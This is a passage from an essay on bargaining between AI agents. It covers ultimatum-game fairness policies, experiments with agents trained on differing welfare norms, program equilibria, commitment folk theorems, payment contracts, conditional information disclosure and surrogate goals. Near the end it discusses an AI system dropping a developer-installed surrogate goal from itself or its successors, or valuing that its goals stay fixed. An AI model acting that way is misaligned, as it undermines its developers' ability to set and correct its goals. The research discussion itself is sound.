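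The proposer can reduce this loss by applying the same reasoning to the responder. The proposer thinks a responder who wants 5 is asking for 1 too much. Suppose the proposer offers 5 in two games out of five and 4 in the rest. The responder then gets 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3.33 = 4 on average, which is what the proposer thinks it deserves, so holding out for 5 gains it nothing. The proposer still gets about 5, and the average loss falls to 1.

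Stuart Armstrong reached the same division in a different way in the comments on the 2013 essay. He suggested that each player should get what the other considers a fair share for it, which gives the proposer 5 and the responder 4 and wastes the remaining unit. Neither player can then gain by exaggerating its claim, but other commenters objected that neither can lose by it either. A proposer who claimed 9 would still get 5, but would leave the responder with 1. Under Yudkowsky's version, a player who makes a greedy claim gets slightly less, but a little more is wasted.

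All of this assumes that the proposer adapts to the responder's policy. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, considers this the main weakness of the proposal. The responder fixed its policy without adapting to the proposer, to avoid being exploited, and the proposer may have done the same. Against a proposer who will keep 9 whatever happens, a responder who follows the policy gets 0.56 on average, less than the 1 it would get by accepting. The policy would still prevent serious conflict if almost every capable agent adopted it, but DiGiovanni doubts that they would. The best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet, and agents with different histories or prior beliefs will expect different opponents.

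### Agents trained on different norms

Ideas of fairness differ among people. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes ultimatum game experiments in which Kenyan farmers rejected almost half of all offers of 30 per cent and were less willing to accept low offers than the other group tested. AI systems could inherit such differences from their developers.

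In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when agents follow different principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes, which they call "normative disagreement". They express each principle as a welfare function, which scores an outcome for both players together. Their simplest bargaining game is a repeated, lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers.

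| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A utilitarian welfare function, which adds up the payoffs, favours Bach. An egalitarian one, which ranks outcomes by the worse-off player's payoff, favours Stravinsky. A third, which multiplies the payoffs, favours tossing a coin between the two. All three treat the players impartially, so the players can disagree even if neither is selfish.

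The researchers also used a grid game in which two agents collect coins. The agents can collect some coins only by acting together, and these coins benefit one agent more than the other. For comparison, the researchers included the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an ordinary coin game, each of which has one obvious way to cooperate. They trained two kinds of agent. One, amTFT, learns to maximise a given welfare function and switches to punishment if its partner seems to be cheating. The other, LOLA, has no explicit welfare function, but takes into account how its learning will affect its partner's. Agents then played either with the partner they had trained with or with one from a separate training run.

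In the two comparison games, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse when they shared a welfare function and much worse when they didn't. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues from earlier in 2021, gives payoffs for Bach or Stravinsky, averaged over 40 training runs. Pairs of utilitarian amTFT agents from separate runs got 3.87 and 0.97, close to the ideal 4 and 1. Pairs of inequality-averse agents got 2 each. When a utilitarian agent played an inequality-averse one, both got 0.00, so they failed to coordinate essentially every time. LOLA agents got 2.69 and 1.34 with their training partners but only 1.30 and 0.70 with agents from other runs, because different runs had settled on different outcomes.

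When the players in the bargaining coin game held different norms, the result depended on which player held which norm. On a scale where 0 is complete failure and 1 is the best result under either norm, one pairing scored 0.12 and the reverse pairing scored 0.92. Probably, an agent who gained less from the shared coins took extra ones to even things out, and its utilitarian partner mistook this for cheating. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing each other for moves that were meant to be fair.

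"Norm-adaptive" agents carry a list of acceptable welfare functions. If such an agent sees its partner following a different function on the list, it picks again at random instead of punishing. In Bach or Stravinsky, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no function in common. In the coin game, making one agent norm-adaptive raised the bad pairing's score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

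Flexibility also has a drawback. In the working draft, the agents announce their lists of functions and choose at random from those that appear on both. Player 1 prefers the utilitarian outcome, and player 2 prefers the equal one.

| | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on highest total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

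This is another game of Chicken, but over norms instead of demands. Each player does better by insisting if the other is flexible, and both get nothing if both insist. Stastny and colleagues also show that better design can't entirely remove the problem. If each agent's policy is part of an equilibrium for its own norm, neither agent can get more from a clash of norms than it would under whichever norm is worse for it. In this game, that means at most 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. An agent that does better than this against many different norms must be exploitable by someone.

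These experiments show that impartial norms are enough to cause conflict when they are incompatible, but not how common such conflict would be in practice. The researchers chose the welfare functions by hand, gave the agents full knowledge of each other's rewards, and left them no way to discuss their differences. In later theoretical work, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé try to limit the loss from conflict instead of reconciling the norms. They show that, under certain assumptions, agents that can read each other's programs have reason to guarantee that each gets at least the payoff of the efficient outcome it likes least, known as the Pareto meet minimum.

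### What would hold an agent to its refusal

The buyer in the warehouse example may sincerely intend to refuse. But if the supplier is certain to start the fire unless paid, paying costs 30 and refusing costs 50, so the buyer would now prefer to give in. The supplier may have made the threat because it foresaw this.

The supplier has a similar problem, because the fire would gain it nothing once the buyer has refused. If nothing binds the supplier to its threat, the buyer can call its bluff without a special policy. The policy matters when the supplier is bound or has a reputation to protect, and in those cases keeping to it hurts the buyer.

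Reputation can also give the buyer a reason to keep to its policy. Suppose that paying once would lead to a demand for another 30 in every later period, while refusing would end the threats. Refusing costs an extra 20 now, which is worth it if each period counts for more than 0.4 times as much as the one before. But this works only if future threateners hear about the refusal and there are enough future encounters to matter. Reputation also offers little protection when the stakes of a single encounter are high enough, as Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem*.

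Otherwise, someone other than the buyer has to control the decision, for example through a law against paying ransoms or a delegate who has no authority to pay. Committing to refuse threats is less dangerous than committing to a high demand, because two agents that refuse threats can still trade peacefully if they agree on what counts as a threat, while two that both demand 60 will clash. The threatener still has to learn of the commitment in time.

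Human responders often reject low offers even in a one-shot game, which suggests that anger or a sense of fairness can act as a commitment. The agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiments kept to their norms because training had fixed their behavior. An agent that can reconsider its policy would need some other reason to keep to it, such as being updateless, and the other side would need to be able to see that reason.

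Rejecting offers at random is also hard to verify and enforce. A responder who is offered 4 and privately draws "reject" would rather draw again, and the proposer can't see whether it does. The proposer also can't tell from one rejection whether the responder accepts such offers five times out of six or never. The responder would have to publish its acceptance probabilities beforehand and use a random draw that both sides can check. Something would still have to stop it from accepting the 4 after drawing "reject".

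## Conditional commitments and contracts

An agent that refuses threats or rejects unfair offers commits to its policy unilaterally, and has to hope the other side learns of it in time. Two agents can do more if each can commit on the condition that the other does too. For example, A could commit to accepting an even split on the condition that B makes the same commitment, so neither would have to risk going first. Agents can make such conditional commitments through computer programs, lawyers, contracts or price guarantees.

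### Programs that read each other

Game theorists usually start with the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two rational players who can't commit do badly.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does (6 instead of 4 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects). Both players therefore defect and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both cooperated.

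In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 4. If A submits any other program, B's program defects and A gets at most 2. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. LaVictoire and colleagues (2014), who found the same idea in earlier work, call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs.

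CliqueBot compares texts and ignores behaviour. If B adds a blank line to its copy, the two programs defect against each other even though they follow the same rule. Two developers who had the same idea but wrote it in different programming languages would also end up with 2 each.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that simply cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates what the other program would do against it and copies the result. Two such programs don't simulate each other forever, because at each level the simulated program might simply cooperate. Each level above then copies that choice. If ε is 0.05, this takes about 20 levels on average. A player who submits a program that always defects gets 6 with probability 0.05 and 2 otherwise, or 2.2 on average, so cooperating is better. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat,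 a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed that programs can also cooperate by proving things about each other. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot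 therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that a program that simulates can also cooperate with one that looks for proofs, so two developers don't need to use the same method, let alone the same text. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that Oesterheld's simulation-based program can't run more than one simulation without risking never finishing, so it works poorly with more than two players. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more, and the simulations could multiply faster than the random stops end them.

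No player gains by submitting a different program, but each would gain by disobeying its own. If both programs choose to cooperate, a player who could override its own and defect would get 6 instead of 4. An enforcer therefore has to show each program the other's true text and ensure that each player takes the action its program chose. The enforcer doesn't need to know the payoffs or judge what is fair. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out the actions. If it doesn't, something else has to enforce them.

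### The commitment folk theorem

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) develops a general theory of such commitments. In the paper, a "device" is anything that chooses a player's action in response to the other player's device, such as a program, an agent or a newspaper advertisement.

Conditional commitments can contradict each other. Suppose two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each commitment device respond to the other device rather than to the action it produces. Each advertisement must then determine a definite price for every advertisement the rival might place. A promise to match the rival's advertised price meets this requirement. But if every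 shop makes that promise, no shop can win customers by cutting its price, and all may charge what a monopolist would.

In another of their examples, a divorcing couple can hire lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If the payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each spouse does at least as well with a flexible lawyer as with any other choice, whatever the other spouse does. Either spouse can also act without a lawyer, and so without any commitment. Kalai and colleagues call a set of devices voluntary if it always leaves players this option.

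Their theorem uses each player's minimax value, which is the most the player can get when the other player does everything possible to keep its payoff down. For player 1 this is

v₁ = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the players' strategies, which may be random, and u₁ is player 1's expected payoff. Player 2's value v₂ is defined in the same way. The theorem holds for any two-player game with finitely many actions. It states that there is a set of voluntary devices with the following property: for every probability distribution γ over the game's outcomes, if u₁(γ) ≥ v₁ and u₂(γ) ≥ v₂, then some Nash equilibrium in the choice of devices gives the players the payoffs of γ. In other words, suitable devices can support any outcome, or lottery over outcomes, that gives both players at least their minimax values. Game theorists call results of this type folk theorems,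 after a similar result for repeated games.

In the proof, each player submits a proposed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the proposed lotteries are identical, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the remainder to draw an outcome. As long as one player picks its number at random, the remainder is random too, so the other player can't influence the draw. If the lotteries differ, each player carries out its fallback action, chosen to hold the other to its minimax value, so neither gains by proposing a different lottery.

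Kalai and colleagues use a simple game to show why the shared draw is useful. Each player can fight or give up. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give up, each gets 0. Fighting is always better for a player who can't commit, so both fight. If a fair shared draw decides who gives up, each gets 5 on average. If the players could only randomise separately, they would sometimes both fight and sometimes both give up, and the highest equal average they could reach is 3.125 each. Tennenholtz had already proved a folk theorem for program games, but it covers only outcomes that players can reach by randomising separately.

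The player who loses the draw would gain by ignoring it, since fighting yields 2 and giving up yields 0. The enforcer must therefore be able to make the loser give up. It must also keep each number hidden until both players have submitted theirs, because a player who saw the other's number could choose the winner. Sealed envelopes or cryptography would do this. In one of the paper's suggestions, each player publishes a large number, the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can tell how many primes there are until the player reveals them, and the result depends on whether the two counts match.

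### Which equilibrium the agents reach

These theorems leave open which equilibrium the agents will reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player's minimax value is 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once the players have suitable devices. Another equilibrium is a lottery in which both cooperate one third of the time, and A defects while B cooperates the other two thirds. This gives A about 5.33 and B 2. Efficient equilibria can give A anything from 2 to about 5.33, so the ability to commit turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a bargaining problem.

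The theorem helps even less if the agents were dividing 100 to begin with. In the Nash demand game, every division was already an equilibrium without devices, and each player's minimax value is 0 because the other can demand everything. Conditional commitments add lotteries, but they leave all the old equilibria in place, including the one in which both players get nothing. They can also make disagreement harmful. If A's device proposes a 60–40 split, B's proposes 40–60, and both use the fallbacks from the proof, each demands the full 100 and neither gets anything.

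Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They describe an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. The two would probably pick different contracts without talking, but Kalai and colleagues think an ordinary conversation would be fairly likely to lead them to the same one. This is plausible if both care mainly about making the sale, but if the contracts differ a lot in price, each side can use the conversation to insist on its favourite.

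The two sides could agree to choose between their favourites at random, but a side that expects to win without the draw may refuse it, as with the coin toss in the 60–40 game. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add that asking the two sides what they expect may not help, because each has a reason to claim it would have won. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore look for agreements that improve on every outcome the players might have reached, using "token games" that keep the original strategic conflict but raise the payoffs.

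More carefully written conditions don't solve the problem either, as DiGiovanni and colleagues show with their scheduling game. Each player gets 3 if the meeting is in its own favourite slot, 1 if it is in the other's, and 0 if there is no meeting. To avoid a clash with a stubborn opponent, player 2 could submit a program that accepts slot 1 if the other program is "always slot 1", and otherwise insists on slot 2. But suppose player 1 expects player 2 to submit either this flexible program or "always slot 2". If player 1 puts the chance of the flexible program above one third, its best choice is "always slot 1". If player 2 reasons the same way about player 1, both submit stubborn programs and there is no meeting. Like a policy of yielding to earlier commitments, the flexible program rewards the behaviour it is meant to cope with. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a renegotiation step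 that takes effect after such a failure.

### Contracts with payments

A contract can change what each action is worth to agents while leaving them free to choose their actions. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell developed this idea for AI agents in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022). The agents learn by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and coming to favour those that bring more reward. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract that sets out how much reward the agents will transfer to each other in different circumstances. If all the others accept, the transfers are binding. If any of them vetoes the contract, they play the game without one.

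In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the contract could make anyone who defects pay the other player 3. A player who defects against a cooperator then gets 3 instead of 6, which is less than the 4 it would get by cooperating. If both players defect, the fines cancel out and each gets 2, while a player who cooperates against a defector gets 4. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does.

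Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe the whole state of the game and have a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. This is a stronger kind of result than a folk theorem. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each agent's plan is its best choice at every point in the game, including points the agents never reach. This rules out equilibria that rest on threats an agent would not want to carry out.

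The result depends on the proposer's position. The other agents will accept any contract that gives them slightly more than refusing would. The proposer keeps the rest, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B gets 2 if it refuses. A can propose that both cooperate and that B pays A 1.90. B then gets 2.10 and A gets 5.90, so nearly all the gain from cooperation goes to A.

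This settles the division by giving one agent the right to make the only offer, as in the ultimatum game. People often reject lopsided offers in that game, and so would an agent that follows Yudkowsky's policy of making unfair offers unprofitable. If nobody has assigned the right to propose, the agents may fight over who gets it. The theorem also assumes that the agents are in equilibrium, so the proposer knows what the others expect to get by refusing. But in the 60–40 game, B may expect to get 60 without a contract while A expects B to get 40. If A then offers 45, B refuses, and they may well clash.

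The researchers tested contracts in simple one-move games and in longer simulations of traffic, pollution control and the use of a shared resource. In most of these settings, agents with contracts learned to get close to the highest possible total reward. Learning to use contracts can be difficult because an agent can't tell what a contract is worth until it knows how everyone will behave under it. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), uses a training method that helps with this. The experiments are good evidence that payments can remove the temptation to exploit others, but weaker evidence about agents that disagree over how to share the gains, since one agent always makes the proposal.

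An agent that signs a contract may still gain by breaking it unseen or by refusing to pay. The enforcer therefore has to observe whatever the payments depend on. If it can detect every defection, any fine above 2 makes both players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If it detects only half of them, the fine has to be above 4. The enforcer must also be able to collect the fine, for example by holding a deposit. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically, can hold the deposit if its code has no flaws and it receives correct information about what the agents did.

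### When both sides can promise payments

Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee of efficiency can fail when two agents can make proposals. The reason is clearest when each player can make binding promises to pay the other and neither can veto the other's promises.

Suppose A and B each promise to pay 3 if the other cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These promises have the same effect as the fine in the contract above, so both cooperate, the payments cancel out, and each gets 4.

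But A can do better by making different promises. It promises to pay B 10 if A itself cooperates, which makes cooperating so expensive that A is sure to defect. It also promises to pay B 1.10 if A defects and B cooperates. B then gets 2.10 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so B cooperates. A gets 6 − 1.10 = 4.90, up from 4, but the players' total falls from 8 to 7.

B can't prevent this by choosing its own promises more carefully. If both players cooperate, they get 8 in total, so at least one gets no more than 4. That player can use the same trick to get almost 5, whatever the other has promised. So no fixed pair of promises can keep both players cooperating.

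A's promise to pay 10 commits A to being stubborn, as the bet does in Schelling's house example. Giving B a veto would help only if A had no other way to bind itself. An enforcer could refuse to register promises that penalise a player for its own cooperation, but A could make the same promise to someone else, and the enforcer would have to find out about it.

### Disclosing private information safely

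When players have private information, their choice of device can convey some of it. Kalai and colleagues describe two players who can't talk but must both go to the right place to dig up a treasure. It is equally likely to be at player 1's home, player 2's home or a third place, and each player knows only whether it is at her own home. Without devices, they can find it at most two times out of three. Suppose instead that each player chooses a "stubborn" device, which stays at home, if the treasure is there, and a "flexible" device otherwise. A flexible device goes to the other player's home if her device is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. The players then always find the treasure.

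In bargaining, a player may have reason to hide what it knows. In Fearon's war example, A offered $30 without knowing whether war would cost B $20 or $5. The offer was worth $58 to A on average but carried a 30 per cent risk of war. If B could prove its cost, they could avoid war. B would prove a low cost to get $45, so A could infer from silence that the cost was high and offer $30. A would get $65.50 on average, and B would do no worse. Economists call this unravelling, because when players are willing to disclose good news, others take silence as bad news.

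Unravelling can fail if the proof also reveals something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example from earlier work on war, in which a country can prove its strength only by letting in inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. The other country could then attack that point, whether or not the two sides had settled. Suppose such an attack would cost B $10. If B's cost of war is low, it gets $45 − $10 = $35 by letting in the inspectors and $45 by fighting without disclosing anything. B therefore keeps the inspectors out, and A goes back to its risky offer.

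Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that discloses information only if the other side's device guarantees how that information will be used. B's device would reveal B's strength and weak point only to a device that never attacks the weak point and offers $45 if B's cost is low. A's device would make this offer only in return for the disclosure. Both sides must submit their devices before they learn anything from each other, so A can't choose its device after seeing B's information.

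The general version works the same way for any number of players. Each player learns its own private information, called its type, and then submits a device. The prescribed device discloses the player's type only to players who have also submitted the prescribed device. It takes the agreed action if everyone has submitted it, and otherwise helps punish the player who deviated. The punishers can therefore share information among themselves, while the deviator learns nothing from them.

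Their theorem states that such devices form an equilibrium for any achievable set of payoffs that gives every type of every player at least what it could get while being punished. If player j has type t, the condition is

x(t) ≥ max over a of E[u(a, τ) | t],

where x(t) is the payoff j gets under the agreement, a is any action j could take, and τ is the others' punishment, which may depend on their own types but not on j's. The right-hand side is an average over the other players' types, since a deviator doesn't know them. Efficient agreements that meet this condition are therefore possible in equilibrium, even when each player starts with information the others lack.

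An earlier theorem, in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), covers players who can make conditional commitments but can't prove their types. It needs an additional condition, incentive compatibility, which means that no player would gain by pretending to be a different type. This condition can rule out efficient outcomes. For example, Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of a good will sometimes fail to trade even though both could gain. Conditional disclosure removes the need for this condition because players prove their types instead of reporting them.

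The theorem needs strong assumptions. Players must start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is, be able to prove their exact type, and share a random signal that they all trust. Their devices must also recognise each other and bind the players completely. In the war example, A would gain by attacking once it knew the weak point, so the enforcer must control what A does after the exchange of information as well as the exchange itself.

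Di Giovanni and Clifton also replace the requirement for identical devices with programs based on Oesterheld's. Each program simulates the others to check whether they would disclose their information and keep to the agreement, and it occasionally cooperates without checking so that the simulations end. A shared random signal determines when the programs skip the check, so they all stop simulating together, which allows the method to work with more than two players. A deviator can exploit the unchecked cooperation, but it gains at most about 2ε times the highest payoff in the game. If ε is 0.01 and the highest payoff is 100, the gain is at most about 2.

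An agent's code may contain private information that it wants to protect, so letting other agents read the code creates a new problem. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies could inspect each other fully but would report only their commitment devices' decisions. If a copy tried to send out information that another agent's device had blocked from disclosure, the box would delete its contents. The agents would not need a mediator to make decisions for them, but they would all have to trust the box to detect every leak.

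Each agent would also have to show that the code it shared controls its behaviour. This may be especially hard for neural networks, whose commitments may be spread across a huge number of learned parameters instead of appearing in a few readable lines of code. Di Giovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated in advance.

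## Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to make conflict less harmful when it breaks out, while refusal policies and contracts are meant to prevent it. Reducing the harm is difficult because, as the 60–40 game showed, an agent that loses less in a clash has more reason to risk one. To avoid this, a surrogate goal gives the agent something else to lose, so that it takes a clash as seriously as before but the damage falls on something its owner doesn't value.

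Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The name comes from Tobias Baumann's 2017 blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Baumann imagines a woman who wants money but wants even more to stay alive, so others can threaten to kill her unless she pays. She decides to also care strongly that nobody ever makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. She replaces her utility function U, which gives her payoff from each outcome, with U + V, where V is a large penalty for any outcome that contains such a sphere. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay, because the sphere would horrify her, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives.

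People can't easily decide to care about something new. Baumann mentions outrage at flag burning as a possible human example, with the flag standing in for the country's success, but he calls the comparison debatable. Developers could give an AI system a surrogate goal from the start, so he considers AI the more realistic application.

### A threat to advertise and a threat to burn money

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has instructed the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements, so she can threaten to burn the money instead.

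Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and gain Alice $200, and that the advertisements would cost Bob $400 in lost sales.

| | Agent gives in | Agent refuses and Alice acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens to advertise** | Alice +200, Bob −200 | Alice −100, Bob −400 |
| **Alice threatens to burn $100** | Alice +200, Bob −200 | Alice −100, Bob 0 |

The agent doesn't know whether Alice is bluffing. When she threatens to advertise, it should give in if it thinks she is more likely than not to do it, because refusing would then cost more than $200 on average. With the surrogate goal, the agent also counts burning $100 as a $400 loss, so it gives in under the same conditions.

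If Alice is sure to carry out her threat when the agent refuses, and the agent gives in with probability 0.6, either threat earns her an average of 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = $80. Bob loses an average of 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 400 = $280 if she threatens to advertise, but only 0.6 × 200 = $120 if she threatens to burn money. The threat to burn money therefore leaves Bob $160 better off on average without making Alice worse off.

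The surrogate goal protects Bob only from the harm of a threat that Alice carries out, so it helps most when that harm is much larger than the demand. The agent still gives up Bob's place in the market as often as before, and Alice still wastes $100 whenever the agent refuses and she carries out her threat. Baumann suggests combining a surrogate goal with other defences against extortion.

### Baumann's requirements

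A surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with its owner's other goals. The woman in Baumann's example objects only to platinum spheres of one exact size, which don't occur in nature, so she can pursue her other goals as before. She could also make the surrogate goal dormant until somebody threatens to make such a sphere.

The surrogate goal should also be unrelated to the original one, or a threatener can attack both at once. If Bob's agent cared about stopping false claims about his company, Alice could violate that goal with the same advertisements that cost him sales. Even if the goals are unrelated, she might put more pressure on the agent by threatening both to advertise and to burn money. Baumann therefore prefers surrogate goals without an upper limit. If the agent minds the burning of $200 twice as much as the burning of $100, Alice can increase the pressure by threatening to burn more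 money, without adding advertisements.

Alice must also believe that the agent has the goal, because she will choose her threat based on what she thinks it cares about. If she wrongly takes the goal for a trick, she will threaten to advertise, and the agent will respond as it would have without the goal, so Bob is no worse off. Baumann adds that an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to keep it secret, since people who know about it can exploit it. It is therefore easier to announce the goal before adopting it.

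The last requirement, which Baumann calls threatener-neutrality, is that the surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If the goal left Alice worse off, she might punish Bob for adopting it. She would target his actual business, because that is what he cares about when he decides whether to adopt the goal. If the goal made Alice better off, she and others would have more reason to threaten him.

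Neutrality is hard to maintain because the cost of carrying out a threat can change. A new mining technique could make platinum spheres cheap, or industrial demand could make them unaffordable. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal that becomes easier or harder to threaten in the same circumstances as the original one, or using a rule that picks a suitable surrogate goal for each situation. Burning money does fairly well here, since carrying out either threat costs Alice $100. But if the advertisements also exposed her to a lawsuit that would cost her $50 on average, she would have to burn $150 for the costs to match.

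### What sets it apart from refusing or paying

A policy of refusing every threat could protect Bob's place in the market as well as his sales. But if it worked, Alice would get nothing instead of the $80 she expects from threatening him, so she has a reason to fight it that a surrogate goal would not give her. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying any tougher policy, so that any threateners who punish the tougher policy will target the surrogate goal.

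Bob could also pay Alice a fixed sum to leave him alone. In the example, any payment between $80 and $280 would make both of them better off. But as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, Bob would need to know how Alice would otherwise have behaved. If she thought the agent would give in with probability 0.9, she would expect to gain $170 from the threat and would turn down $100. If she put the probability at 0.3, she would expect to lose $10 by making the threat, so Bob would be paying her not to do something she wasn't going to do anyway. With a surrogate goal, Bob doesn't need to estimate what Alice would have done, because the agent responds to the surrogate threat as it would have responded to the original one.

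The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that Bob's agent needs only a policy for responding to surrogate threats, not a new set of values. The policy has to be concession-equivalent, meaning that whatever Alice demands, the agent is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat. Such an agent might not mind if somebody burned money, as long as it responded to Alice's threat to burn $100 as it would have responded to her threat to advertise.

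The general definition includes a cost ratio, r. The agent must be equally likely to give in to the default threat and the surrogate threat when the default threat would cost the threatener r times as much to carry out. In the example so far, r is 1. If r were 2, the agent would be as likely to give in if Alice threatened to burn $50 as if she threatened to spend $100 on advertisements. A higher ratio can compensate threateners who doubt that the agent will respond to the surrogate threat as promised.

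### Why either side might deviate

When r is exactly 1, Alice has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat and might threaten to advertise anyway. Bob can give her a reason by making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for her. If burning $95 has the same effect on the agent as $100 of advertisements, the surrogate threat is worth $82 to Alice and the default threat only $80. This also makes threatening Bob a little more attractive, because Alice now expects to gain from a threat if she thinks the agent will give in with a probability above 32.2 per cent, instead of 33.3 per cent.

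Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead give in less often to default threats. If it gave in to them with probability 0.5 and to surrogate threats with probability 0.6, threatening to advertise would be worth only $50 to Alice. But she might make that threat anyway, perhaps because she hadn't understood the surrogate goal. Bob would then lose $300 on average instead of $280, because the agent would refuse more often and Alice would run the advertisements.

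Once Alice has switched to threatening to burn money, Bob would like the agent to refuse every time, because giving in costs him $200 and refusing costs him nothing. But if Alice expects this, the surrogate threat is useless to her and she will go back to advertising. So Bob has to leave the decision to the agent and not pick a tougher one now that he has less to fear. For a related reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk favours adopting the surrogate goal before settling any demands, so that whoever sets them still has something to lose.

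An agent that really has the surrogate goal doesn't share Bob's temptation, because it wants to stop Alice from burning the money. But it may want to get rid of the goal. Yudkowsky, who thought of a similar device independently, raises this problem in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. In his version, developers make an AI system regard a meaningless event, writing a particular code on a piece of paper, as the worst thing that could happen. Extortionists would then threaten to write the code, and an error that reversed the system's goals would fill the universe with harmless bits of paper. Yudkowsky thinks the device would fail. The system would realise that the event was likely only because its own goals singled it out, so it would leave the event out of the goals of any successor it built.

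Baumann accepts that an agent might remove the surrogate goal, or add another surrogate goal to protect the first, but he doesn't think the problem is insurmountable. The agent could also value keeping its goals as they are, although this might prevent it from changing them later for a good reason. If the surrogate goal is dormant until triggered, the agent doesn't yet mind the event, so it seems to have no reason to remove the trigger. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals. It would take surrogate threats seriously because that was the best policy according to its original goals. This solution has the same difficulties as updatelessness itself.

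### When only the threatener knows her costs

Alice may also stick to the original threat because it has less downside for her than Bob realises. If both knew each threat's exact downside for her, Bob would need to make the surrogate threat only slightly more attractive, as Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out. Otherwise, he needs a margin for error.

In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) calculates the loss from such a margin. In his model, the target can hand over an amount R or refuse. If it refuses, the threatener can back down, which gives both of them 0, or carry out the threat. If she carries out a default threat, the target loses T and she gets θ_O. If she carries out a surrogate threat, the target loses nothing and she gets θ_S. Only the threatener knows θ_O and θ_S, which include effects on her reputation and the reactions of third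 parties. Baumann assumes that she finds the surrogate goal fully credible, so she threatens it whenever θ_S > θ_O.

If she carries out her threat with probability p, the surrogate goal saves the target, on average,

p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O).

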